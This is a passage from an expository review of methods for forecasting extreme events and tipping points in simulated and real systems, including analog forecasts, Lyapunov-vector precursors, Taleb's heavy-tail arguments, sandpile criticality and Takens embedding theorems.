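Finding the resting point required knowing the equations. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) replaces some of that knowledge with machine learning. It uses a reservoir computer, a network in which only the output connections need training, to predict and suppress extreme events in simulated systems, including the same pair of circuits.

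### Forecasts from similar past states

Bialonski, Ansmann and Kantz (2015), in *Data-driven prediction and prevention of extreme events*, tested the search for similar past states on a larger system. They simulated a chain of 100 excitable units, which respond to a strong enough stimulus with a pulse of activity. Each unit had a voltage-like variable and a recovery variable, and was connected to its five nearest neighbors on either side. The units usually oscillated gently, with a period of about 68 time units. About once every 6,500 time units, a pulse started somewhere and spread through the chain. The intervals between these extreme events looked random, so the time since the last one did not help predict the next.

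To imitate field conditions, Bialonski and colleagues observed only the voltage-like variables. Their training record lasted 100,000 time units and contained 13 extreme events. For each unit, they combined its latest three values with those of its two nearest neighbors on each side, which gives 15 numbers. They searched the training record for the most similar set of 15 and used the unit's next value there as the forecast. They repeated this for all units and fed the forecasts back in, which let them predict as far ahead as they liked. Embedding theorems explain why past values can substitute for the unmeasured variables.

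On 66 new events, the hit rate was above 80% at lead times below 14 time units. It fell to about 50% at 19, 26% at 30 and 11% at 70. Half the events were therefore predictable only within about the last third of an ordinary oscillation. The chance of a false alarm was 0.1% for a forecast of 30 time units and 30% for one of 200.

They then made a forecast every 10 time units and slightly disturbed the units where they expected an event to begin. During 204,000 time units no extreme event occurred, although about 31 would have been expected. Of the 262 alarms, 28% were false, even though fewer than 0.4% of the forecasts produced a false alarm. Correct alarms outnumbered expected events because some disturbances only delayed an event, which then triggered another alarm.

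### Forecasts from the growth of disturbances

Consonni and Magri (2026), in *Precursors of extreme events and critical transitions*, report the best scores. Their theory covers fast-slow systems, in which some variables change much faster than others. One of their examples, the Van der Pol oscillator, has a fast variable x and a slow variable y. Usually x stays close to a value that depends on y, and small disturbances to x die away at a rate of about x² − 1. As y changes, x drifts towards 1 or −1, where the rate reaches zero and x jumps to a different value. This is the same loss of stability that causes critical slowing down.

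Consonni and Magri track covariant Lyapunov vectors, the directions in which small disturbances grow or shrink. The fast and slow directions are clearly distinct far from an extreme event but begin to mix as one approaches. One precursor is the angle between the two sets of directions, which triggers a warning when it becomes too small. The other compares the actual growth rate of a disturbance in a fast direction at a given moment with the rate calculated from the system's equations with the state held fixed. The two rates normally agree, and a large difference triggers a warning.

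| Simulated system | Events | Angle precursor | Growth-rate precursor | Average lead time of growth-rate precursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bistable Rössler (3 variables) | 297 | 100% precision and recall | 100% precision and recall | 7.9 time units |
| Coupled excitable units (10 variables) | not given | not applicable | 100% precision and recall | 31.9 time units |
| Modified Lorenz-96 (81 variables) | 90 | 98.9% precision, 100% recall | 100% precision and recall | 0.12 time units |

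Recall is the share of events that were predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an event. Only the growth-rate precursor had perfect recall and precision on all three systems. In the Lorenz-96 model, a simplified representation of the atmosphere, the angle precursor gave one false alarm, but its average lead time was more than twice as long.

A forecaster might not achieve these remarkable scores in real time. Consonni and Magri know the equations exactly and set a different threshold for each system. They also calculate the directions with an algorithm that uses the system's later path, which a forecaster doesn't have. A forecaster who could calculate that path from the equations would already know whether the event was coming. *Critical Transitions and Perturbation Growth Directions* (2017) approximates the directions using data only from the past and the near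 future. *Estimating covariant Lyapunov vectors from data* (Martin, Sharafi and Hallerberg, 2021) estimates them without the equations, for records with up to 128 dimensions. Combining these approaches with the new precursors would be a fairer test.

### Learned forecasts of tipping points

A search for similar past states can't predict a tipping point that the system has never reached. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (Liu-Schiaffini, Singer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for this situation. Caltech's *Forecasting Tipping Points with AI* (2026) describes the university's research in this area as taking key steps towards models that can predict irreversible shifts in climate and other systems.

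One method is to train a neural network only on data from before the tipping point. The network learns how the system changes over time and predicts the system's future. The forecaster checks this prediction against a physical law, such as the conservation of mass. Because the network has learned only how the system behaves before tipping, its predictions tend to violate the law around the time the real system would tip. The forecaster treats a large enough violation as a warning of the tipping point.

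One test used a simplified model of low clouds that break up as carbon dioxide increases, with conservation of mass as the only check. In the example Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues present, the method predicted the tipping point 2.45 years ahead with an error of about 10 days. Critical slowing down was a poor guide in the same model, because the correlation showed no rising trend in any of the five variables and the variance rose only in cloud cover.

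They also simulated the flow over a wing whose angle gradually increases until it stalls. The only physical law they used was that the fluid can't be compressed. A network trained on a smoother flow still predicted the stall in a more turbulent one. But when the wing turned about 15 times faster, the alarms tended to come after the stall.

The alarm threshold comes from runs in which no tipping point occurs. With n independent samples, the method can guarantee a maximum false-alarm rate with confidence 1 − δ, but the lowest rate that it can guarantee is

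ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, this is about 14% with 100 samples, and guaranteeing 1% takes about 18,000. The rate applies to each forecast separately, so a forecaster who repeats the check for long enough will probably get a false alarm. In a test without a tipping point, two of the three types of network avoided false alarms at the strictest setting. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues say that avoiding them is difficult at any looser setting if the record is long.

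### Jumps without a loss of stability

Critical slowing down happens only if the pull towards the resting state weakens. A system can also jump while the pull stays the same, if enough random pushes happen to go in one direction. Giorgini, Lim and colleagues (2020) study such jumps in *Precursors to Rare Events in Stochastic Resonance* and propose looking for the pushes themselves.

Their model is a particle that sits in one of two valleys while a regular force moves it back and forth and noise disturbs it. If the forecaster knows the total force F and the noise strength σ, the random push at each moment is whatever the force doesn't explain:

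push = (observed velocity − F) / (√2 σ)

Most jumps follow nearly the same path, and the pushes along it build up in a particular way, growing exponentially at first. In one simulation, this build-up peaked, and the particle crossed into the other valley four cycles of the regular force later. The warning is longer when the valley is less stable. Giorgini and colleagues can't predict jumps in which the pushes build up in some less likely way.

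This reply only partly succeeds. Each push in the model is independent of the ones before it, so a run of pushes to the right doesn't make the next one more likely to go right. The run helps the forecaster only because it has already moved the particle closer to the other valley. Many such runs will end before the particle crosses, and the simulations don't show how many false alarms they would cause.

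### What the forecaster needs besides the record

Of these methods, only critical slowing down works without detailed knowledge of the particular system, and it works only for some kinds of tipping point.

| Method | What the forecaster measures | What the forecaster must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Critical slowing down | One variable, at regular intervals | A reason to expect the right kind of tipping point |
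| Circuit threshold (Cavalcante and colleagues) | The state of the driving circuit | The unstable resting point and past events to set the threshold |
| Similar past states (Bialonski and colleagues) | One variable in every unit | The map of connections and a record that includes past events |
| Growth of disturbances (Consonni and Magri) | The full state | The equations, the number of slow variables and a threshold |
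| Build-up of noise (Giorgini and colleagues) | The position over time | The force and the noise strength |
| Learned forecast (Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues) | The state over time, before the tipping point | Many earlier runs and at least one physical law |

The information needed to predict an event can be in the system's own record even if using it requires equations or past events. I(E; X) measures how much someone can learn about the event from the record if they already know how the two are related, and the equations are one way of knowing that. In practice, though, a record may contain a clear warning that nobody can recognize, because the system has never had such an event and nobody knows its equations. Cavalcante and colleagues accept that no single method is likely to find the unstable points in every system.

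Another problem is that most of these systems are nearly closed. The simulated chain of 100 units has no environment, so I(E; Z | X) is zero by construction, and forecasting its extreme events successfully can't show that the record would be enough in a system with outside influences. The experiments still show that a system's internal dynamics can produce extreme events and a short warning of them, which refutes the view that such events are always unpredictable.

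The learned forecasts come closer to a real test, because an outside condition drives the system towards its tipping point. In the main experiments, that condition changes at a steady rate, so the network can learn the trend from the system's past and extend it. When Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues reversed the wing's motion partway, they also trained the network on runs with the reversal. Real conditions can change in ways the network hasn't been trained on. If a government suddenly cut carbon dioxide emissions, for example, the clouds' past record would contain no sign of the decision.

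## The case that no data foretell the individual event

Some researchers doubt that data from either a system or its environment can predict an individual extreme event. Those in finance argue that records contain too few extreme events to show the shape of the distribution's tail. Those in physics argue that a large event can begin exactly as a small one does, and those in probability theory that a large total can come from a single step with nothing leading up to it.

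### Too few events to know the tail

Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader, uses the term "black swan" for a large, consequential event that a given observer did not predict. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, he told a committee of the US Congress that nobody can measure the risk of such events, and that large jumps and crises "do not have predecessors". In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), he gives the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds for 1,000 days and kills on day 1,001. Until then, every meal adds to the statistical evidence that people care about the turkey's welfare.

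Part of the problem is the amount of data needed. Taleb suggests that it takes about 3,000 days of data to estimate the frequency of an event that happens once every 1,000 days, and 15,000 days for one that happens once every 5,000. Even then, if the events are independent, there is a 5% chance that the record contains none.

To estimate the chance of an event larger than any in the record, a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Under a power law, the chance that a value exceeds x is

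P(X > x) = K x^(−α)

where K is a constant and α is the exponent. An event ten times larger is therefore 10^α times rarer. Suppose the largest daily loss in 40 years of trading, or about 10,000 days, is of a size that occurs once in 10,000 days. A loss ten times larger then occurs once in 4,000 years if α is 2, and once in 40,000 years if α is 3. Taleb calculated α for more than 40,000 samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1, so real estimates can easily be wrong by this much.

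More data would help, but only slowly. If the power law is exactly right and the observations are independent, the usual estimate of α from k tail observations has a typical error of α/√k. With 20 observations and a true α of 2.5, the 95% range runs from about 1.4 to 3.6, and the chance of an event ten times larger differs by a factor of about 150 between the two ends. Estimating that chance to within a factor of two would take about 265 tail observations, which is more than a century of trading if the tail is the most extreme 1% of days. According to *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012), samples also usually make tails look thinner than they are, so estimates tend to understate the chance of extreme events.

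Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, argues that extreme value theory doesn't solve this problem. For a power law, its shape parameter ξ is 1/α, so it is just as hard to estimate as the tail exponent α itself. Taleb also examines 43 economic variables. One measure of how heavy a variable's tail is is the sum of the fourth powers of its daily moves. A single day contributed 79% of that sum for the S&P 500 over 56 years, and 94% for silver over 46 years. Under a bell curve, the largest of 10,000 moves would contribute about 0.6%.

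Taleb also found that large deviations in one year didn't appear to predict large deviations in the next, although ordinary volatility did persist from year to year. This is some evidence that the record gives no warning of extremes. However, he compared whole years, so his finding can't rule out the warning that a spell of stress gives over a few days.

Even a correct forecast that an event will pass some threshold may be little help in estimating the damage. Taleb argues that someone may predict a war correctly and still have no idea how many people it will kill. In his data, upward moves of more than 10 mean deviations (the average size of a move) averaged 13.9. Under a bell curve, they would average about 10.2.

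Many distributions fit the same past events equally well but give different predictions outside the range of the data. The event may also be of a kind that nobody has considered. In that case there is no defined event E, and a forecaster can't calculate its entropy.

Data from outside the system may only replace one estimation problem with another. Taleb points out that central banks had many kinds of information before the crisis of 2007–2008 and still missed it, and that errors in fitting a model grow with its complexity. A forecaster who tries to explain stock market crashes by how much banks have borrowed needs to know how likely extreme borrowing is. The forecaster also needs to know how the market behaves at levels of borrowing that have never occurred, and has no more crashes to learn from than before.

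This argument is convincing about long-run frequencies if the tail is heavy and the forecaster knows nothing else about what produces it, but it is much weaker about individual events. Someone who sees a flood wave pass an upstream gauge can warn the town below without knowing how often such floods happen. An outside variable can help when the forecaster can measure it in time. If the forecaster has to predict it too, the problem has only moved to that variable. In Taleb's example, the turkey's record contains no warning of its slaughter, but the farmer knows the date. The information is in the environment, which is consistent with Taleb's definition, since an event can be a black swan to one observer and not to another.

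### Avalanches that begin alike

The physicist Per Bak's argument is about how events grow, and it would apply even if everyone knew the exact shape of the tail. It is based on the sandpile model, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), in *Self-organized criticality*, used to show how a system could settle by itself into a state with avalanches of all sizes. A common version uses a square grid:

1. Drop a grain of sand on a randomly chosen square.
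2. If a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbors. Grains that cross the edge leave the grid.
3. If this gives any neighbor four grains, it topples too, and so on.
4. When no square holds four grains, the avalanche is over. Its size is the number of topplings. Drop the next grain.

Nautilus' *The Amazing Autotuning Sandpile* explains that the average settles at about 2.125 grains per square, whether the grid starts empty and grains pile up or starts overloaded and avalanches carry sand over the edge until the pile is stable. Bak and colleagues, whose numbers represent slopes instead of grains, found that avalanches ten times larger were about ten times rarer, up to a limit set by the size of the grid. Removing 10% of the links between squares did not detectably change the exponent of this relationship.

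When a grain lands on a square that already holds three, the square topples. The avalanche ends there unless a neighboring square also holds three grains, in which case it continues and may cross the whole grid. Every avalanche starts with one grain added from outside and the same first toppling, so its final size depends on the grains already on the squares it reaches. Bak's 1996 book *How Nature Works* concludes that catastrophes such as mass extinctions could happen without any external trigger.

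In *Earthquakes as a self-organized critical phenomena* (1989), Bak and Tang considered the size of an earthquake unpredictable because it depends on minor details of the Earth's crust. In a later debate, quoted in *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* (2015), Bak wrote that the state before a large event is "essentially identical to a precursor state of a small event".

Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997), in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, used this to argue against earthquake prediction in general. They reasoned that large earthquakes could be predicted only if they were unusual events that came from specific physical states. But the consensus at a 1996 meeting in London was that the Earth is in a self-organized critical state, in which any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on countless fine details "throughout a large volume,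 not just in the immediate vicinity of the fault". Nobody can measure all of these accurately, and no existing theory could turn the measurements into a forecast. They concluded that individual earthquakes are probably inherently unpredictable. They also doubted that reliable precursors exist, which is a separate, empirical question.

The weakest step is the one Geller and colleagues take when they cite the power law in earthquake sizes as support for self-organized criticality. The coherent-noise model also produces a power law, even though its parts never interact. *Rethinking Earthquake Prediction* disputes the step for a different reason. A large earthquake lowers the stress around its fault, and the region may take a long time to become critical again. If so, its return to the critical state is a long-term warning.

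Even in the sandpile, avalanches are unpredictable only to someone who lacks the details, because nothing in the rules is random once a grain has landed. Anyone who knows the whole grid and where the next grain will land can calculate the exact size of the avalanche. In the entropy formula, H(E | X, Z) is zero if X is the complete grid and Z is the landing square. Someone who knows only the grid can simulate dropping the next grain on each square and count how many squares start a large avalanche. Bak and colleagues measured avalanche sizes in much this way, pushing each barely stable square in turn and restoring the pile after each push. Runestone Academy's textbook section *SOC, Causation, and Prediction* therefore goes too far in saying that the state of a critical system can't show whether a large avalanche is due. That is true for a forecaster who knows only that the pile is critical,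 but not for one who has the full grid.

Nobody has anything like the full grid for a real fault, so the practical conclusion may still hold. But it doesn't rule out every kind of forecast. Bak accepted that events in these models cluster in time and space, and he expected a region with no large earthquakes for thousands of years to stay quiet for a long time. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality* adds that long correlations allow probabilistic forecasts, such as how likely two very large events are to occur in a row. Some models that organize themselves in a similar way do have precursors to large events. In *Precursors, aftershocks, criticality and self-organized criticality*, these occur because the model's parts have a hierarchical structure. Pepke and Carlson, in *Predictability of Self-Organizing Systems*, found a precursor in the spatial pattern of small events that worked particularly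 well in their models.

The argument also doesn't show that the environment contains no useful information. If the fault is the system, many of the details that Geller and colleagues describe are in its environment. They claim that nobody can measure those details well enough.

Bak and Taleb also disagree about whether the frequency of events can be predicted. Bak thought that the long-run distribution of event sizes was predictable even though individual events were not. Geller and colleagues likewise recommend statistical estimates of earthquake activity over 30 to 100 years. Taleb argues that such estimates are unreliable when the distribution has a heavy tail.

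### One big jump

A large total, such as a year's losses, can build up over many steps or come almost entirely from one. Which is more likely depends on the tail of the distribution of individual steps. If two independent steps follow a bell curve, a total of 10 standard deviations is about 72 billion times more likely to consist of two steps of 5 than of one step of 10 and one of 0. If the steps are instead always at least 1 and follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, a total of 100 is about 16,000 times more likely to consist of 99 and 1 than of 50 and 50.

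For n independent steps with the same heavy-tailed distribution, the general rule at a high level x is

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ n × P(X₁ > x)

*Laplace's first law of errors applied to diffusive motion* (2024) explains the connection with the largest step. If each of n steps has a small chance p of exceeding x, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about np. The total therefore has almost the same chance of exceeding x as the largest step does, and when the total is very large, one step is nearly always responsible. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) also includes some distributions whose tails fall faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) notes the rule's importance for modelling financial ruin in catastrophes, where one enormous claim can cause ruin when thousands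 of ordinary claims do not.

To see what the rule means for warnings, suppose that each heavy-tailed step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the level. Over 20 steps, the total has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of exceeding it. After ten ordinary steps, only ten remain, so the probability has fallen to about 1 in 10,000. It keeps falling until the jump occurs, and a forecaster watching the total sees nothing unusual beforehand.

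With thin tails, by contrast, an extreme total usually builds up over many steps. If the steps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that 20 of them add up to more than 20 is about 1 in 260,000. Totals that get this far have usually reached about 10 after ten steps, when the chance of passing 20 has risen to about 1 in 1,300. If the total is 19 after 19 steps, the chance is 16%. Earlier steps don't make later ones larger, but they shorten the distance that remains, and the forecaster can see this in the record.

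The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the steps are independent. If large steps cluster in time, the record can show that a cluster has begun. Other kinds of dependence may not help with prediction. In *Big jump principle for heavy-tailed random walks with correlated increments* (2021), the big jump affects the steps after it, which also contribute to a large total, but the steps before it give no warning. The choice of time step also matters. A stock market crash may be a single jump in a daily record, but it consists of many thousands of trades, and the record of those trades may show a build-up.

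Of the three arguments, this one is the most compatible with prediction from the environment. A jump that can't be predicted from past steps may still depend on an outside condition. *The principle of a single big jump* extends the rule to steps whose distribution varies with a background process, and *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) works out how much dependence of this kind is possible while the rule still holds. As in the example of calm and stressed days, someone who can observe the background may know when a big jump is far more likely than usual. The total still becomes large through a single jump, which may still be impossible to predict from the total's own past values.

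### Limiting the damage instead

Taleb's answer to unpredictable events is to limit the losses they can cause. If a loss has an upper limit, its expected size depends much less on the part of the tail that nobody can estimate. Suppose losses are always at least 1 and follow a power law with tail exponent α. The average loss is 3 if α is 1.5 and 11 if α is 1.1, so a modest error in the exponent nearly quadruples it. If losses are capped at 10, the averages are 2.4 and 3.1.

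An investor can set such a limit with insurance or with what Taleb calls a barbell strategy, which combines very safe assets with a small share of very risky ones. As long as Treasury bills are safe, someone with 90% in bills and 10% in risky assets can lose only about 10%, however likely or severe a crash is. Taleb also recommends less borrowing and more idle capital, and compares this spare capacity to having two kidneys. He warns that risk estimates can do harm, because people take more risk when they have a number, even one they know is unreliable.

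A contract that limits one person's loss can expose another to risk. Taleb acknowledges that an insurer who caps every claim may still face an enormous loss if many claims arrive together. A city can strengthen its buildings, but no contract can limit an earthquake's force. How much strengthening is worth paying for depends on how often strong shaking occurs. Limiting exposure therefore reduces the need to predict the individual event, but a city still needs the long-run frequencies that Taleb distrusts.

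## How much of the environment can be read from the system's record

Even when an extreme event has an outside cause, the system's own record may reveal that cause early enough to forecast the event, so people who agree on the cause can still disagree about what to measure. Mathematicians have proved how much information about the environment a record can contain under ideal conditions, and studies of simulated systems give some idea of how much remains under realistic conditions.

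### One variable in place of many

Takens' embedding theorem, stated exactly in Stark's *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* (1999), applies to closed systems without randomness. Suppose it takes m numbers to describe the full state of such a system, but the forecaster measures only one quantity, at regular intervals. The forecaster groups the measurements into blocks of at least 2m + 1 successive values. For typical systems and typical measured quantities, different states always produce different blocks, so a block identifies the state. The next measurement is then a fixed function of the block before it, which the forecaster can estimate from the record without knowing the system's equations.

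The Rössler system, a standard example of chaos, shows how one variable can contain the others:

dθ₁/dt = −θ₂ − θ₃

dθ₂/dt = θ₁ + aθ₂

dθ₃/dt = b + θ₃(θ₁ − c)

Someone who measures only θ₂ can estimate its rate of change from two readings taken close together, and the equation for θ₂ then gives θ₁. With a third reading, they can estimate how fast θ₁ is changing, and the equation for θ₁ then gives θ₃. Under Takens' theorem, something similar is possible for almost any measured quantity, even without the equations. It may take seven readings, which is 2m + 1 with m = 3. With a perfect record of such a system, H(E | X) is zero, so no uncertainty about the event remains.

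### Reading a driver from the system it drives

Takens' theorem requires a system with no outside influences, and Stark points out that these are very rare in nature. A more realistic system has a state x that depends on an outside driver y:

x(next) = f(x, y)

y(next) = g(y)

The driver acts on the system, but the system doesn't act on the driver. Applying Takens' theorem to the two as one large closed system doesn't guarantee that this particular combined system has the required property. The theorem holds only for "typical" systems, so it guarantees only that some systems very close to this one have the property. In those, the driven system may act back on the driver, or the measuring instrument may respond directly to the driver. Neither is realistic for, say, a pendulum pushed by a motor, where the instrument measures only the pendulum's position.

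Stark therefore proved a version of the theorem specifically for driven systems. *Generalized synchronization in the presence of dynamical noise and its detection* (2025), whose title refers to a close relationship between a driver and the system it drives, summarizes the result. If the driven system's state takes m numbers to describe and the driver's takes n, blocks of at least 2(m + n) + 1 measurements of the driven system typically identify both states.

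This is the best theoretical support for the view that the system's record is enough to predict extreme events. I(E; Z | X) is zero even though the driver is entirely outside the system and the forecaster never measures it.

Some periodic drivers are an exception. Stark mentions that the school year affects measles epidemics. A forecaster might be able to infer the point in the school year from weekly case counts, but not from counts taken on the same date every year. More generally, the theorem can fail when the measurement interval is a simple fraction or multiple of the driver's period. Stark also proved a version for cases where the forecaster already knows the driver's state, as in many laboratory experiments.

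### Where the theorems fail

The theorems require the driver to follow a fixed rule. Suppose the water level in a river falls by 10% every hour and rises with the rain that arrives:

level(next) = 0.9 × level + rain

Anyone who knows the rule linking rain to the river's level can calculate all the past rain from the levels. If the rain follows a rule of its own, they may also be able to predict the next hour's rain. But if each hour's rain is independent of the last, even a perfect record of past rain doesn't help predict the next hour's. In that case, only measuring the rain before it reaches the river helps predict the river's next level.

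Stark, Broomhead, Davies and colleagues (2003), in *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing*, extended the theorem to systems with random drivers. *Phase space embedding of electrocardiograms* explains that the result holds for almost every sequence of random pushes, but that the correspondence between blocks and states depends on the sequence. The forecaster therefore has to know the pushes, which requires data from the environment if they come from outside the system. *From the Stochastic Embedding Sufficiency Theorem to a Superspace Diffusion Framework* (2026) adds that these theorems prove only that a suitable correspondence exists. They don't provide a practical method for finding it or a way to tell from the data how long the blocks must be.

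Finite precision can make the reconstruction inaccurate even without randomness. Yap and Rozell (2010) warn in *Stable Takens’ Embeddings for Linear Dynamical Systems* that very small imperfections can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reconstructed state. In the Rössler example, suppose the readings of θ₂ are 0.1 time units apart and each may be wrong by 0.01. Calculating θ₃ involves dividing differences between readings by the square of the interval, so the result may be wrong by about 4. With the common parameter values a = b = 0.1 and c = 14, θ₃ is usually below 0.1. Wider intervals reduce this error but make the estimated rates of change less accurate.

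Systems with many dimensions are also difficult. The required block length grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, but the amount of past data needed to use the blocks grows much faster. If states vary independently in ten directions, finding a past state within about a tenth of the full range of the current one in every direction takes a record of roughly ten billion states. A turbulent fluid can have far more than ten dimensions.

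Finally, an outside influence may not affect the system until the event itself. A crack in a dam can widen for months without changing the water level at a gauge downstream. Until the dam breaks, the gauge's record contains no warning, however long and precise it is. The theorems exclude such cases as untypical because even the slightest leak through the crack would in principle leave a trace in the record, but a trace far below the gauge's precision is useless in practice.

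### The smallest error that any model can reach

All these problems leave the forecaster uncertain about the event. Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2024), in *Limits to extreme event forecasting in chaotic systems*, calculated how this uncertainty limits a forecast. For a given observation, let p be the probability that an event follows. A forecaster who says "no" is wrong with probability p, and one who says "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − p. The best forecaster chooses the less costly risk, so the smallest expected cost is

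min{c₋ × p, c₊ × (1 − p)}

where c₋ is the cost of a missed event and c₊ is the cost of a false alarm. The average of this over all observations is the limit. With the same data, no model can do better, whether it is a simple regression or a neural network.

Yuan and Lozano-Durán also show that the limit lies between two bounds that depend on a version of H(E | X) adjusted for the two costs. If no uncertainty remains, the smallest possible error is zero. Otherwise, entropy and error can differ considerably as measures of how useful a record is. Suppose a record looks ordinary on 95% of days, when an event has a 0.1% chance, and suspicious on the other 5%, when it has a 30% chance. The record removes about 53% of the uncertainty about the event. But if both mistakes cost the same, the best forecaster still says "no" every day, because 30% is less than half, and is wrong as often as someone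 without the record. If a missed event costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the best forecaster raises an alarm on every suspicious day, and the record cuts the expected cost by 70%.

Adding earlier measurements can never raise the lower limit on prediction error, since the best model need not use them. This is consistent with Takens' theorem. The limit falls to zero with enough past values and perfect precision.

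Yuan and Lozano-Durán split a model's error into three parts:

- **Initial conditions:** the error that the best model would still make if it had every variable, but only with finite precision.
- **Unobserved variables:** the additional error that the best model makes when it has only the observed variables.
- **A poor model:** the additional error that the actual model makes compared with the best one.

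The error from unobserved variables is the most relevant to the dispute about the environment. If those variables are outside the system, this error measures how much accuracy the forecaster loses by not having them.

### Two simulated examples

Yuan and Lozano-Durán first applied this to bursts of θ₃ in the Rössler system, with the parameter values above. They counted θ₃ as extreme when it was at least three standard deviations above its mean, which was 2.2% of the time. They normalized the error so that a forecast that ignores the data has an error of 1.

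They then trained a decision tree, a model that forecasts through a series of yes-or-no questions. Its only input was the current value of θ₃, with an uncertainty of 5% of the standard deviation. At a lead time of 0.075 time units, or about 1% of one of the system's rotations, they report a normalized error of 0.3554, although the error shares they print give 0.40. By those shares, the hit rate was 87%, and 24% of the alarms were false. Some of this success is easy to achieve, because θ₃ counts as extreme whenever it is above the threshold, and many of the hits may be for bursts that had already begun.

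The tree's error was close to the smallest possible with its inputs, so a better model would hardly have helped. Giving the tree two earlier values of θ₃ as well lowered that minimum, but at lead times below 0.4 the tree didn't make full use of them. With or without them, the lack of θ₁ and θ₂ quickly became the main source of error as the lead time increased, and imprecise initial conditions mattered much less.

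Under Takens' theorem, the past of θ₃ should typically reveal θ₁ and θ₂. One reason it did not here is that Yuan and Lozano-Durán used only three values of θ₃, while the theorem may require seven. Limited measurement precision is probably a more important reason. A burst begins when θ₁ rises above 14, so a rising θ₁ is a warning. But between bursts θ₃ stays close to 0.1/(14 − θ₁), so when θ₁ rises from 0 to 10, θ₃ rises only from about 0.007 to 0.025. The measurement uncertainty hides this change, which is hundreds of times smaller than the bursts in θ₃. If the system is θ₃ alone, θ₁ and θ₂ are its environment, and at this precision a forecaster has good reason to measure them.

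Their other example is the Kolmogorov flow, a simulated two-dimensional turbulent fluid that a steady force keeps in motion. The extreme events are times when the fluid loses energy to friction at a rate at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. The only observed variable is the strength of one large-scale wave in the flow.

The smallest possible error is above zero even at a lead time of zero, because the wave doesn't fully determine how fast the fluid is losing energy. The error falls as the lead time increases, reaches its minimum at 2.8 times the flow's characteristic time, and then rises towards 1. Energy takes about that long to pass between movements of different sizes until friction removes it, so the wave's current strength predicts the energy loss a little later better than it predicts the current loss. The lead time with the lowest error was the same when a missed event counted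 two or three times as much as a false alarm.

If the system is the rate of energy loss, the wave is part of its environment, and here outside data give a useful warning. But Yuan and Lozano-Durán didn't test forecasts from the past rate of energy loss, so their result shows that I(E; Z) is substantial, but not how much the wave improves on forecasts from the system's own record.

### Estimates in real time and in hindsight

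A forecaster can use only data from before the forecast, but someone who studies the event afterwards can also use what came later. Moser and colleagues use this difference to look for precursors that a forecaster could not yet have seen. They estimate a hidden variable twice, once in real time and once in hindsight. Each estimate is a probability distribution, and they measure the gap between the two by the relative entropy

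D = ∫ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)] dy

where p is the hindsight estimate and q is the real-time one. If later data change nothing, D is zero. If the two distributions are bell curves with the same spread, D is half the square of the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. A large gap before an extreme event suggests that the hidden variable had already changed but that the record did not yet show it.

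The gap, averaged over all possible runs, equals the information that the hidden variable adds about the future record once the past record is known. Measuring the hidden variable at that moment can't, on average, provide more information than this about a coming event, so there is little point in measuring the variable if the average gap is close to zero.

Their simplest model is the one described earlier, in which a hidden damping variable, γ, sets off bursts in an observed quantity, u:

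du/dt = (1.2γ − 0.8)u + 1 + 0.5 × noise

dγ/dt = −0.8γ − 1.2u² + 1 + 2 × noise

γ has to pass about 0.67, where the term in brackets becomes positive. If γ stayed at 2, this term alone would double u every 0.43 time units. As u grows, the term −1.2u² lowers γ again, which ends the burst. Moser and colleagues count a burst as extreme if its peak is in the top 10%.

They take the start of a precursor to be the first moment in the last 1.2 time units before each peak when the gap reaches 0.8. For two bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.8 puts the means 1.26 standard deviations apart. They present two strong bursts and a moderate one. Before all three, the hindsight estimate of γ rose substantially earlier than the real-time estimate, and after the peak the two were much closer. The strong bursts came from brief, large rises in γ, while the moderate one came from a smaller, longer rise,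 which left more time between the start of the precursor and the peak.

The equations help explain why the real-time estimate is late. γ affects u only through their product, so when u is small, γ has little effect on u and noise easily hides that effect. In the formula for the real-time estimate, new data reduce the uncertainty about γ by an amount proportional to u², which is 25 times as large when u is 2.5 as when u is 0.5. The record therefore becomes most informative about γ when the burst is already under way.

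This is good evidence that a precursor can exist before a forecaster can see it in the record, but weaker evidence that measuring γ would produce good forecasts. Moser and colleagues start from bursts that happened, so their comparison gives no false-alarm rate. Strong random pushes also act on γ, so it may fall back below 0.67 before u has grown much.

Even measuring hidden variables may not be enough to predict extreme events if there are many of them. Moser and colleagues also simulated wind over uneven ground, with the average wind as the observed variable and a set of interacting waves as the hidden ones. They sorted the extreme events into three groups. In two of these groups, the waves they examined behaved much as they did at other times, both individually and in pairs. They conclude that the relevant information is in the combined behavior of many waves, so a forecaster who measured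 only one or two would probably miss it.

### Whether a longer history helps

If past values can replace missing variables, a longer history might improve a forecast. *Noise-Induced Predictability Redistribution Across Forecast Horizons of Extreme Events in Chaotic Dynamics* (Velichko and Pham, 2026) tests this on a simulated chaotic system, using data from only one of its three variables. The main run lasted about 50,000 time units and contained 45 extreme events, each typically about 12 time units wide.

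A classifier was trained to forecast, from a history of earlier values, whether an event would peak within a window of 15 time units. The forecast gap is the time between the end of the history and the start of this window. The shortest history covered 15 time units and gave the classifier 30 values. Longer histories, of up to 90 time units, kept those 30 values and added 30 older ones, so any improvement would have to come from the older data.

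Velichko and Pham scored the forecasts with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(hits × correct "no" forecasts − false alarms × misses) ÷ √(alarms × "no" forecasts × events × non-events)

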